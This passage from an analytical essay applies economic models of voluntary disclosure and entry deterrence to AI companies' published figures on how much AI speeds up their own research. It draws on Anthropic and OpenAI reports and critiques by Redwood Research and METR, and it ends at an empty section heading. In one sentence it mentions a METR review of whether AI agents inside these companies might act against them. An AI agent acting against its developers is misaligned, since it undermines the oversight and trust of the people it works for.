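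Feltham and Xie also study a fixed trigger, and according to 上枝, the two separate silent ranges of Wagenhofer's model return under some conditions. The prediction that companies announce excellent news therefore depends on how well they can anticipate an entrant's response. If an AI company faced several possible entrants with different, unknown costs, each improvement in its news might attract one more of them. The company could then be most reluctant to publish its largest speedups (derived).

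### The laboratory test

King and Wallin (1995) tested Wagenhofer's prediction in *Experimental tests of disclosure with an opponent*. In their earlier experiments, a manager held an asset, sometimes learned its value privately, and chose whether to disclose that value before investors bid. For the new test, they added an opponent with preset responses.

上枝 calculates the two partial disclosure equilibria for a trigger of 0.6875 and a loss of 0.5 from the opponent's action, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one, managers stay silent if the value is below 0.426 or between 0.6875 and 0.926. In the other, they stay silent if it is below 0.261 or between 0.6875 and 0.761. Full disclosure is a third equilibrium.

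Ackert and colleagues report that the results favoured partial over full disclosure. The values just above the trigger matter most to this finding, because both partial equilibria predict silence there. Silence about low values is weaker evidence for Wagenhofer's model, since people also withhold bad news in experiments without an opponent. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) describe earlier experiments in which senders often withheld unfavourable information and receivers remained too optimistic about what they had not seen.

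Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, likewise say that experiments have documented many cases of incomplete unravelling. One proposed explanation is that people do not reason through enough steps to see how others will interpret their silence. That could explain why a manager hides a value of 0.3, but not why the same manager would publish 0.6 and hide 0.7.

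Unraveling does sometimes occur, however. Ueeda (2001), in *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?*, ran 16 laboratory markets, each with one seller, three buyers and no opponent. The seller learned the value of a commodity and sent the buyers a message before they made sealed bids. Sellers usually disclosed their information completely. In the markets where lying was allowed, they generally overstated the value, but buyers discounted the exaggeration. Together with these markets, King and Wallin's results suggest that an opponent can reduce disclosure, though the comparison is loose because the two studies differed in other ways.

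### Which speedups a company would announce

If a speedup is common news and the company can predict what would trigger entry, Wagenhofer's model implies that it would announce modest speedups, which would not attract entrants, and very large ones, which are worth announcing even though they would attract entrants. It would withhold those in between (derived). It would also withhold speedups so small that they would disappoint investors.

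Suppose a company's value rises evenly as its measured speedup goes from 1 times (no speedup) to 5 times, and the trigger and D are the same as in the first worked example. The company would publish speedups between about 2.5 and 3 times and those above about 4.1 times, and withhold the rest. These cut-offs only illustrate the predicted pattern, since nobody has estimated how a speedup affects an AI company's value or where the trigger lies.

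In the model, a company can publish only an exact value or nothing, but a real company in the withheld range could still say that AI has "greatly accelerated" its work. If neither investors nor entrants can infer a figure from such a statement, it has much the same effect as silence. The prediction is therefore only that the company won't publish a figure, and it could make many vague claims without contradicting that.

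The model also covers only one decision, whereas a company may measure its speedup every few months. Suppose a company published a speedup of 2.8 times last year and now measures 3.5. In the model, it would withhold the new figure, but outsiders who remember the earlier one would probably suspect improvement rather than bad news. Withholding the figure would then protect the company less than in the model. A company that expected to reach the withheld range might therefore avoid starting a series of published figures (derived).

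The best evidence for a gap would be a dated record of every speedup companies measured internally, with the methods used and the figures they published at the time. Such records might emerge through lawsuits, regulators' requests or the later release of old results. If the prediction is right, the records would show many middling speedups that companies never published, even though they published comparable figures both below and above them. The missing figures should also be common news.

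A gap in the published figures alone would be much weaker evidence, since there may have been no speedups of that size. In the worked example, 28% of all values fall in the upper silent range. Even if every company published its result, five independent figures would all miss that range by chance about 19% of the time, and ten would all miss it about 4% of the time. That calculation assumes that the companies measured the same thing and that the researcher knew in advance which range to check.

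Outsiders can't yet tell whether such a gap exists, because they see only the figures that companies chose to publish. When a company publishes no figure, they don't know whether it withheld a measurement or never made one, which is the uncertainty in Dye's model. Companies may also define a speedup differently, so one company's "2 times" and another's "4 times" may not be comparable.

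## What AI companies have said about research speedups

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both published figures on how much AI helps their own researchers. The headline numbers run from about 3 to 52, largely because they measure different things. People use "speedup" for at least four of them:

- *Code per engineer* is how much code each engineer adds to the company's software, compared with an earlier period.
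- *Fixed-task performance* is how fast or how well AI does a job that someone has specified in advance.
- *Staff estimates* are employees' own guesses at how much more they produce with AI than without it.
- *Research pace* is how much faster the company's models improve because of AI.

Investors and entrants want to know the research pace because it determines when better models arrive. The other measures can rise steeply while the research pace barely changes, because the steps that AI has not sped up still take as long as before. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times as fast. Making a tenth of the work 52 times as fast therefore makes the whole job only about 1.11 times as fast, while making half of it eight times as fast makes the whole job about 1.8 times as fast.

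### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, has figures for everything on this list except research pace. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Human code review also became a bottleneck as the volume grew, which Anthropic describes as a case of Amdahl's law.

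By November the number was much larger. In the amended prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic said that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions in September. Anthropic may have counted code differently in the two documents. If it did not, the volume of code rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and it is hard to believe that research sped up nearly as much.

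The figure of 52 comes from a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the general public, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The figure measures how much faster the finished code runs, not how fast Claude worked, and it depends on how much room for improvement the original code left. Anthropic warns against treating it as a real-world training speedup and puts more weight on the comparisons between models and with people.

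In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

The essay also describes an experiment in which Claude agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did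 not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic thinks people's remaining advantage over AI is in choosing what to work on. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic put that result in a footnote, but a company that wanted only to impress investors could have left it out.

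### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) is mostly about how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, and a researcher can run many agents at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day. Running time doesn't measure how much of the agents' work was useful.

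OpenAI's other figures suggest that much of the work still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. It believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research but gives no figure for the pace of research, which it expects to rise more slowly than its measures of activity.

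Some of these qualifications disappeared as the figure spread. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that the agents produced more than three days of "research output" for each day that humans worked, although OpenAI had measured only effort. The investor Tunguz was more careful, comparing the agents to a second and third shift that the company has to pay for.

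### The dispute over the fourfold estimate

Anthropic first published the fourfold estimate in the technical report on Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that outsiders could not tell what the employees had been asked or how seriously Anthropic took their answers. An employee might mean that this week's tasks would take four times as long without AI. But some of those may be low-value tasks that the employee would never have started without AI.

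Redwood proposes a stricter measure, *serial labour acceleration*. This is how much faster every employee would have to work, at everything and without AI, to be as useful to the company as they are now with AI. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that the figure for Anthropic is about 1.55.

It also offers a rough way to turn this measure, L, into research pace. With computing power held fixed, research on better algorithms speeds up by about L^0.55. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs, so

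overall speedup = (2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3.

| Labour speedup L | Speedup of research on algorithms | Overall speedup of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 7.6 | 5.4 |

Redwood considers any value from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent. Across that range, a labour speedup of 4 would mean an overall speedup of between 1.3 and 2.1, so an outsider who knew exactly how much AI helped Anthropic's staff would still not know the company's research pace.

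The 40 in the last row comes from Anthropic's claim that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. By Redwood's formula, a gain of 40 would multiply the pace by more than five. Either Anthropic's view of how labour turns into progress is very different from Redwood's, or its survey measured something much weaker than serial labour acceleration.

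Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is also sceptical of the fourfold figure. In February, Anthropic's researchers had estimated a twofold gain from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Todd thinks such informal surveys over-represent the employees who use AI most, and cites a study by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He thinks a 1.6-fold labour gain would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. Todd relies partly on Redwood's guess, so his view does not independently confirm it.

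Anthropic's June essay addresses some of the criticism without mentioning Redwood. It specifies the comparison employees made, refers readers to a fuller account of the method, and acknowledges that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. It also cites METR's finding on overestimation. It does not give Anthropic's own estimate of serial labour acceleration, which Redwood had requested. Redwood's 1.55 is an outside guess, so the true figure remains very uncertain, but both sides expect it to be below 4.

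### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

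Anthropic gave METR non-public materials for the review, and METR also drew on private information from an earlier review. Readers know more evidence exists but have to rely on METR's judgement of it. An arrangement like this could let a company prove a speedup without publishing the details of its methods (derived). Competitors would still learn of the speedup if the evaluator announced the result.

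The risk report and the prospectus gave Anthropic opposite incentives. It benefits from showing that its models contribute little to automated research when it argues that they are safe, and that they contribute a lot when it sells shares. Readers who compare the two kinds of document have some protection against exaggeration in either direction (derived), but they would have much more if both used the same measure.

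Anthropic has come closest to stating its research pace in a warning in its prospectus. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company said that it might imminently reach what its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It based this on internal estimates and on its expectations for future models, not current ones. Redwood gives the threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress. If that definition still held in November, the two sources together suggest that Anthropic was in effect telling investors the pace had not yet doubled.

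Anthropic also warned that its data arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. In a July note on measuring AI research ability, METR (2026) said that judging acceleration from the capabilities of finished models involves the same delay. METR added that reports of AI's contributions to research overrepresent successes.

### The quieter developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The study examined whether AI agents inside these companies might act against them, not research speed. Each company let METR examine non-public evidence and then approved which parts METR could publish, but none had editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR says it left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes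 otherwise.

As of December 2026, neither Google nor Meta appears to have published a set of speedup figures comparable to Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The same seems true of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the leading Chinese developers, none of which took part in METR's pilot. Technical reports and earnings calls may contain individual claims.

An AI company's silence about research speedups is hard to interpret. The company may have no news, as in Dye's model, or it may be withholding bad or good news.

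### What outsiders can check and competitors can use

The published claims differ in how far outsiders could verify them and in what a competitor could gain from them. The judgements in this table are derived.

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What a competitor could use |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer (Anthropic) | Nothing without access to the codebase | Little |
| 52 times on the code test (Anthropic) | Whether released models do well on a similar test | A way to track its own models |
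| Fourfold staff estimate (Anthropic) | Only the description of the method | Little |
| Agents' work on an open safety problem (Anthropic) | Much of it, by trying to repeat the experiment | A way to organise agents for research |
| 3.1 agent-workdays (OpenAI) | Nothing without usage records | A benchmark for how heavily to use agents |
| Interventions on longer tasks (OpenAI) | Nothing without session records | An idea of how much supervision agents need |

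Results from narrow experiments are the easiest to check but reveal the least about research pace. Claims about the whole organisation are harder to check because they depend on private records. The most practical details for competitors may be about spending. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and one at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. A competitor could plan a budget around those numbers, but it would still have to work out what to do with the agents. OpenAI says it weighs openness against protecting security and proprietary information.

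In the entry models, a company may stay silent but may not lie. Critics have not suggested that Anthropic or OpenAI invented a figure, and both companies attached substantial caveats to their claims. American securities law also makes a company liable for materially false statements in a prospectus. But the claims do not fit the models' assumption that a disclosure reveals exactly what the company knows, because outsiders must still guess at the pace of research from a true statement about lines of code or agent hours.

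Investors who reasoned like Grossman's apple buyers would assume that each company's research is moving at the slowest pace consistent with its figures (derived). Kahn's article suggests that some readers are less sceptical.

### Stated reasons and the market motive

OpenAI says it published its figures to inform public debate, encourage a norm of disclosure and help the field agree on measurement standards. It wants a rule requiring AI companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic's essay likewise presents its data as a reason for governments and the public to prepare. It says the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that people outside AI companies should help decide what to do.

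Both companies have also used speedup claims to make a business case. Two days after OpenAI published its figures, its finance chief repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), an article about the company's growing advantages. The article connected the agents' work to better models and infrastructure for customers. Anthropic published its essay in the same month that it announced a confidential draft filing for a share sale (Anthropic, 2026). Its later prospectus told investors directly that Claude's help in building its successors was "continuously accelerating our pace of development".

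The prospectus presents faster research as both an advantage and a necessity. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on a Reuters review of the draft, Anthropic told investors that it needed a continuous series of new models to stay competitive. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Disclosure in a prospectus is only partly voluntary. The law requires companies to describe their business and its material risks, but no rule required Anthropic to report figures about its code.

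A company might publish the same results to inform the public or to attract investors, so the timing of a publication doesn't show which motive mattered more. OpenAI's support for a mandatory disclosure rule is more informative. In the worked example of the entry game, an incumbent that cared only about its market value, and could keep entrants out by staying silent, would oppose such a rule before it knew what it would have to disclose (derived). OpenAI may expect competitors to enter regardless of what it publishes, it may think the rule would hurt its rivals more, or its stated reasons may be sincere.

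OpenAI has promised to keep reporting. If it still publishes the same measures after the results start to disappoint, investor relations will be a less convincing explanation for its disclosures.

### Who needs outside capital

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that a private sale of shares to other technology companies brought the total to $107.3 billion, though some of the proceeds went to existing shareholders.

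OpenAI is still a private company. Its 2025 accounts became public through press reports, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises. Your AI Reference (2026) gives the size of OpenAI's March fundraising, and the Indian Express describes the company as preparing to list its shares too.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Operating loss in 2025 | $8.06 billion | $20.92 billion |
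| Largest share sale or funding round reported in 2026 | $107.3 billion in November | $122 billion in March |
| Valuation at the time | About $1.1 trillion | $852 billion |

Anthropic has enough money for now. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, and its operating loss for the third quarter was $567 million. But Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Unless revenue keeps growing quickly, Anthropic will have to raise more money from investors.

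Investors who bought Anthropic shares in November received about a tenth of its outstanding shares. In the earlier share-issue example, publishing good news became worthwhile only when a company was raising money equal to most of its own value. By that standard, the sale alone gave Anthropic's continuing owners only a modest reason to accept more competition in exchange for a higher share price (derived).

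The restrictions on selling shares weaken that reason further for the people in charge. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes and cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, so they had more to gain from an immediate price rise. OpenAI had a larger operating loss than Anthropic in 2025 and has yet to hold its first public share sale, so it probably now has the stronger incentive to publish good news (derived).

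In the model, investors and competitors are separate audiences, but in this market they overlap. Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude, owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and its parent company took part in the November private sale. Google would lose money as a shareholder if a disclosure harmed Anthropic, even if it gained as a competitor.

The need for capital could help explain why Google and Meta, which can pay for much of their AI work from established businesses, have published less than Anthropic and OpenAI. It explains xAI less easily, because xAI does not appear to have published comparable speedup figures even though its owner, SpaceX, raised $75 billion in its own public offering in June 2026. SpaceX could also point investors to its rockets and satellites, and xAI may have had less to report.

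## Whether a speedup claim invites or deters entrants

The entry game assumes common news, which is good for the incumbent and raises an entrant's expected profit. A research speedup may instead be *firm-specific news*, which is good for the incumbent but lowers an entrant's expected profit. An entrant could earn less if the incumbent improves its models faster than anyone else.

Smith, who calls the two kinds "systematic" and "idiosyncratic", thinks this may be the most important condition in models of disclosure and competition. He suggests that news of significant technological progress may be idiosyncratic.

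When good news is specific to the company, the company no longer has to choose between impressing investors and deterring entrants. In the earlier two-type example with an entry cost of 12, companies with good news stayed silent to keep the entrant out. Suppose instead that the entrant would earn nothing if the company's news is good and 20 if it is bad. A company that publishes good news now keeps the entrant out and is worth its full 100, which is more than investors would pay for a silent company. Only companies with bad news stay silent, so the entrant enters against them and they are worth 30.

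### Shared demand and private costs

In *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, Darrough (1993) studied two companies that already compete and have private information about either demand or their own costs. Demand is common to both companies, but each has its own costs, and Darrough notes that all the results on demand and cost depend on this difference.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. An incumbent and an entrant each choose the output that maximises their own profit. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. They earn the following amounts before subtracting the entrant's entry cost.

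| What changes | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 400 |
| Buyers will pay 30 more per unit | 900 | 900 |
| The incumbent's unit cost falls by 30 | 1,600 | 100 |
| Both companies' unit costs fall by 30 | 900 | 900 |

An entrant that must spend 500 to enter would stay out unless it learned that demand had risen. If entry cost 300, it would enter unless it learned that the incumbent's costs had fallen.

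When both companies' costs fall, they earn exactly what they would if demand had risen. Darrough makes the general point that higher demand is equivalent to lower costs, and that what matters is whose decisions the news affects. So a speedup that the entrant can copy counts as common news, even though it concerns technology rather than customers (derived).

Darrough also found that if each company had to commit to a disclosure policy before learning its news, its choice would depend on how the companies compete.

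| Private information about | Companies choose how much to produce | Companies choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Shared demand | Never disclose | Always disclose |
| Own costs | Always disclose | Never disclose |

If companies choose how much to produce, a competitor that learns of a company's low costs expects it to produce a lot and cuts its own output. If they choose prices, the competitor expects a low price and lowers its own. Publishing even firm-specific good news can therefore hurt a company that competes on price, if the competitor is already in the market or would enter anyway. Darrough finds that, without a prior commitment, companies that compete on price would rarely disclose their costs if their products were close substitutes.

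Smith suggests using the quantity model where production is inflexible and the price model where it is flexible. Frontier AI has features of both cases, because companies commit to computing capacity years in advance but can change their prices at any time (derived).

### Low prices as a warning

In 1982, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published the classic model of an incumbent that deters entry by revealing its strength. The incumbent's costs are either high or low, and the entrant can make a profit only if they are high. The entrant can't see the costs, but it sees the incumbent's price before deciding whether to enter.

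A low-cost incumbent may charge less than the price that would maximise its current profit, to avoid being mistaken for a high-cost one. The price must be low enough that a high-cost company would not gain by matching it. If keeping the entrant out is worth 30 to a high-cost company, matching the price must cost that company at least 30. When the two types charge different prices in equilibrium, the entrant can infer the incumbent's costs from its price, and it enters in exactly the cases where it would have entered with full information.

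The signal reverses when all firms in an industry have the same costs. Harrington (1987), in *Oligopolistic Entry Deterrence under Incomplete Information*, found that a high price then deters entry, because the entrant infers from it that industry costs are high. An entrant that sees a low price must therefore judge whether the incumbent has its own cost advantage or costs are low for every firm.

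Unlike an incumbent's price cut, a speedup claim costs almost nothing to make. A company with a real private advantage could support its claim with actions that a slower competitor could not afford, such as frequently releasing better models at low prices (derived). Even these actions are ambiguous, since a company may use its investors' money to sell at a loss to build a customer base.

### When demand and costs are both uncertain

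Orhun (2011), in *Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor*, models an incumbent that knows both the demand for its product and its costs. Each can be high or low, so there are four types of incumbent. The incumbent reveals both facts or neither. As in Feltham and Xie's model, it doesn't know the entrant's entry cost, so a more attractive market makes entry more likely but not certain.

The entrant earns the most when demand is high and the incumbent has high costs. Suppose it would earn 8 in that market, 5 with high demand and a low-cost incumbent, 4 with low demand and a high-cost incumbent, and 1 with low demand and a low-cost incumbent. If all four types of incumbent are equally likely and all stay silent, the entrant expects to earn 4.5. Both low-demand types would then rather publish, because the truth makes their markets look less attractive than that average. The average for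 the two remaining types is 6.5, so the high-demand, low-cost type publishes as well. Only the high-demand, high-cost type stays silent, so outsiders can infer its demand and costs from its silence.

An incumbent with high demand and high costs always wants to hide, but it gains nothing from silence. In Orhun's basic model, which has no investors, this is the only equilibrium outcome unless companies choose at random. Hiding can work when the incumbent has to borrow and might default. An incumbent with low demand and high costs may then stay silent too, so that lenders mistake it for a more profitable one. Its silence also makes the high-demand, high-cost incumbent harder for an entrant to identify.

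Orhun (2019), in *Voluntary disclosure and market competition*, tested these predictions on American service companies. Among companies with little debt, those with high demand and high costs tended to avoid disclosure. Among companies with a lot of debt, those with high costs were less likely to disclose, whether demand was high or low. The findings fit the theory about which companies prefer not to disclose, but they don't establish that withholding information deterred entrants.

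If an AI company discovered that AI greatly speeds up research but had no lead of its own, it would resemble the high-demand, high-cost type (derived) and have the most reason to keep quiet. A company with both a speedup and a private lead would want to publish the two facts together, because the speedup alone might attract entrants.

### The argument that a claim invites entry

No published model settles which kind of news a speedup claim carries, so the arguments in this part and the next are derived. The argument for invitation has three premises:

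1. The claim persuades entrants that AI can do a useful share of AI research.
2. An entrant could get a similar speedup from models it can buy.
3. The speedup would raise the entrant's profit after entry or reduce what it must spend to enter.

A potential entrant may not need a published claim to learn whether AI speeds up research, because any company that can afford to compete at the frontier can also afford to buy the leading models and test them with its own researchers. It can't easily reproduce the experience of a whole organisation that relies on them, so it learns more from a claim about company-wide use than from one about a single task.

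The second premise holds only if the models on sale are good enough. Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold speedup was for Mythos Preview, which most outsiders could not buy. An entrant that buys an older model might get the same speedup several months late, or a much smaller one. It would also need researchers who can supervise the agents, as OpenAI's staff still do.

AI companies' own marketing weakens this objection. The companies want customers to believe that their models will speed up the customers' research, and an entrant can be a customer. A company's claim to investors that its speedup is unique is hard to reconcile with its claim to customers that they can buy it.

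Even a speedup that is easy to copy might not make entry profitable, because others can copy it too. In the example where the speedup cuts everyone's costs by 30, a lone entrant earns 900 before its entry cost, up from 400. If the news attracts two more entrants, four companies share the market and each earns 324, which is less than the 400 a lone entrant would have earned without the speedup.

### The argument that a claim deters entry

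The argument for deterrence needs four premises:

1. The claim persuades entrants that the incumbent is improving faster than they could.
2. The lead compounds, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones.
3. The speedup depends on unreleased models and computing power that an entrant cannot get.
4. An entrant earns less the further it is behind.

Every incumbent, even one with no lead, would like potential competitors to believe the first premise. An entrant should therefore discount a claim it can't check.

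A lead can also grow without compounding. An incumbent whose research moves at twice the entrant's pace gains a year of ordinary progress on the entrant each year. If the entrant acquires the same speedup after one year, the gap stops growing, and the entrant trails by only six months at the new pace. The lead compounds only if the speedup keeps increasing as the models improve.

That may happen, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, and experiments still need computing power. Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling effective research labour speeds up work on algorithms by only about 46% if computing power stays the same. Better models would have to overcome these diminishing returns to produce an ever-growing lead.

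The premise about unreleased models conflicts with the incumbent's need for revenue. A company earns money from a model by selling access to it, and an entrant may then be able to use the model too. The company can keep its best model private for longer if the gain to its own research is worth more than the lost sales. The need for computing power keeps out a small start-up for longer than it keeps out a large technology company that already owns data centres.

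*Deterrent Disclosure* (Glaeser and Landsman, 2019) cites a 2018 finding by Bloomfield and Tuijn that competition leads companies to announce capacity expansions. Such announcements commit a company to producing more, which makes the market less attractive to others. An AI company that pairs a speedup claim with large orders for computing power would give entrants a more tangible reason to stay away than the claim alone (derived).

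The fourth premise depends on what customers will pay for. If they will pay only for the best model, an entrant a year behind may earn almost nothing. If many are content with a cheaper and somewhat weaker model, the entrant could cover its costs without catching up.

### How much the entrant can copy

Most speedups would probably be partly copyable. An illustration with invented numbers shows how this affects the entrant. Suppose a speedup raises its expected profit by 10 if it can copy everything and lowers it by 6 if it can copy nothing. If *s* is the share it can copy, and the two effects count in proportion, its profit changes by

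10s − 6(1 − s) = 16s − 6.

The change is zero when s is 37.5%. A claim makes entry more attractive if the entrant believes it can copy more than that, and less attractive if it believes it can copy less.

The entrant's decision can change at a share other than 37.5%, depending on what it previously expected to earn by entering. An entrant that expected to lose 4 would enter only if it could copy at least 62.5% of the speedup. One that expected to gain 2 would be deterred only if it could copy less than 25%.

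The assumption that the effects are proportional also matters. In the earlier example with two companies, the entrant gains 500 if it can copy the whole cost saving and loses 300 if it can copy none, which is the same ratio of 10 to 6. But an entrant that can copy half of the saving earns 400, as it did before, so the turning point is 50%, whereas it would be 37.5% if *s* were the probability of copying everything. Partial copying is worth less than an equal chance of complete copying because the entrant's profit rises faster the more it copies.

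Entrants will also differ in how much of the speedup they can copy. One with experienced engineers and its own computing power might copy 60% and gain 3.6, while another might copy 20% and lose 2.8. The same claim could then attract the more dangerous competitor and deter the weaker one.

### Announcing that a technology exists

*Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models an announcement that closely resembles a speedup claim. A leader that has developed a new technology and applied for a patent can announce this without explaining how the technology works. A follower then decides whether to pay for its own research. The follower is not an entrant, because it already sells in the same market.

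The announcement affects the follower in two ways. It reduces the reward for successful research, because the follower can no longer hope to be the only company with the technology. It also makes success seem more likely, because the leader has shown that the problem can be solved. The second effect is stronger when the two companies' research is more closely related. Angenendt and Ganglmair measure this with a correlation, τ, from 0 to 1:

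follower's chance of success = (1 − τ) × prior + τ × belief that the leader succeeded.

In the paper's numerical illustration, the prior is 0.5 and research costs the follower 1/3. The follower's success is worth 2 if the leader has failed, but only 0.375 if the leader has succeeded, which is the expected saving on fees for licensing the leader's patent.

At a correlation of 0.2, the follower would pay for research if the leader always stayed silent. After an announcement, it has a 60% chance of winning 0.375, and the expected reward of 0.225 doesn't cover the cost, so it does no research. At a correlation of 0.9, the follower would not pay for research without an announcement. Once it learns that the leader has succeeded, its chance rises to 95% and the expected reward to about 0.36, just enough to cover the cost. With these numbers, announcements deter research when the correlation is below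 about 0.64 and trigger it above about 0.78. Between those values, the follower does no research whether or not the leader makes an announcement.

Frontier AI companies train similar kinds of models on similar hardware, so they can probably learn a lot about their own chances from one company's success at automating research (derived). That makes a speedup claim more likely to invite entrants. The lack of a patent may strengthen this effect. In the model, a follower that does no research can still get the technology through a licence or, if the patent fails, from the published application. If the leader kept its method secret and refused to license it, the follower would have to succeed on its own or fall behind. With the paper's profit figures, the follower's success would then be worth 2 whether or not the leader had the technology. An announcement would raise the follower's estimate of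 its chances without reducing the reward, so it could only encourage the follower (derived). To deter research, the leader would need an advantage so large that even a successful follower would earn little.

Angenendt and Ganglmair tested the model with 1,797 press releases in which American companies announced pending patents between 2015 and 2021. Industries whose companies described their products in more similar terms were less likely to have any of these announcements. This matches the model's prediction about correlation, although similar products are only a rough sign of similar research.

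### Companies that publish patents early

Glaeser and Landsman studied 206,636 successful patent applications that public companies filed in the United States between November 2000 and the end of 2006. The patent office publishes an application after 18 months if the company also seeks protection abroad. Otherwise, it publishes the application when it decides whether to grant the patent. Companies can ask for earlier publication, and many do. The applications in the sample became public after 446 days on average, although the companies could have waited 949 days.

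Companies that faced more competition for customers published sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in industry concentration, which means less competition, was associated with publishing about three months later. Companies also published sooner after import tariff cuts made it easier for foreign competitors to sell in the United States, and later after tariff increases. The tariff results are better evidence of cause and effect because companies have less control over tariffs than over the structure of their industry. Glaeser and Landsman found no sign that companies changed their behaviour before the tariffs changed.

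The study separates competition for customers from competition in technology. Apple and Intel, for example, patented similar inventions but didn't sell competing products, whereas Apple and Nokia both sold smartphones. Companies waited slightly longer to publish patents that later received more citations, which suggests they worried about others building on their ideas. A broader measure of technological competition had no detectable effect.

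Evidence that early publication drove competitors away is weaker. When a company had published earlier, competitors' products were less similar to its own three years after the patent's approval, but the effect was small and barely statistically significant. Its direction counts against the alternative explanation that companies publish early to find buyers for licences, since licensing should make products more similar.

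Other research that Glaeser and Landsman describe supports the distinction between the two kinds of news. Huang and colleagues, who also used tariff changes to measure competition, found that more competition led companies to publish fewer earnings forecasts. A good forecast may reveal strong demand that competitors can exploit, while a patent reveals an advantage they can't legally copy. James (2014) found that public statements about research were associated with more patenting by competitors in communications equipment and less in pharmaceuticals. Disclosures about research can therefore attract or discourage competitors, depending on the industry.

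Companies that relied more on outside capital published their patents somewhat sooner, which suggests that attracting investors was also a motive. A speedup claim could offer an AI company the same combined benefit, but the company usually wouldn't have a patent to stop competitors from using the method (derived).

### Publishing results and keeping methods back

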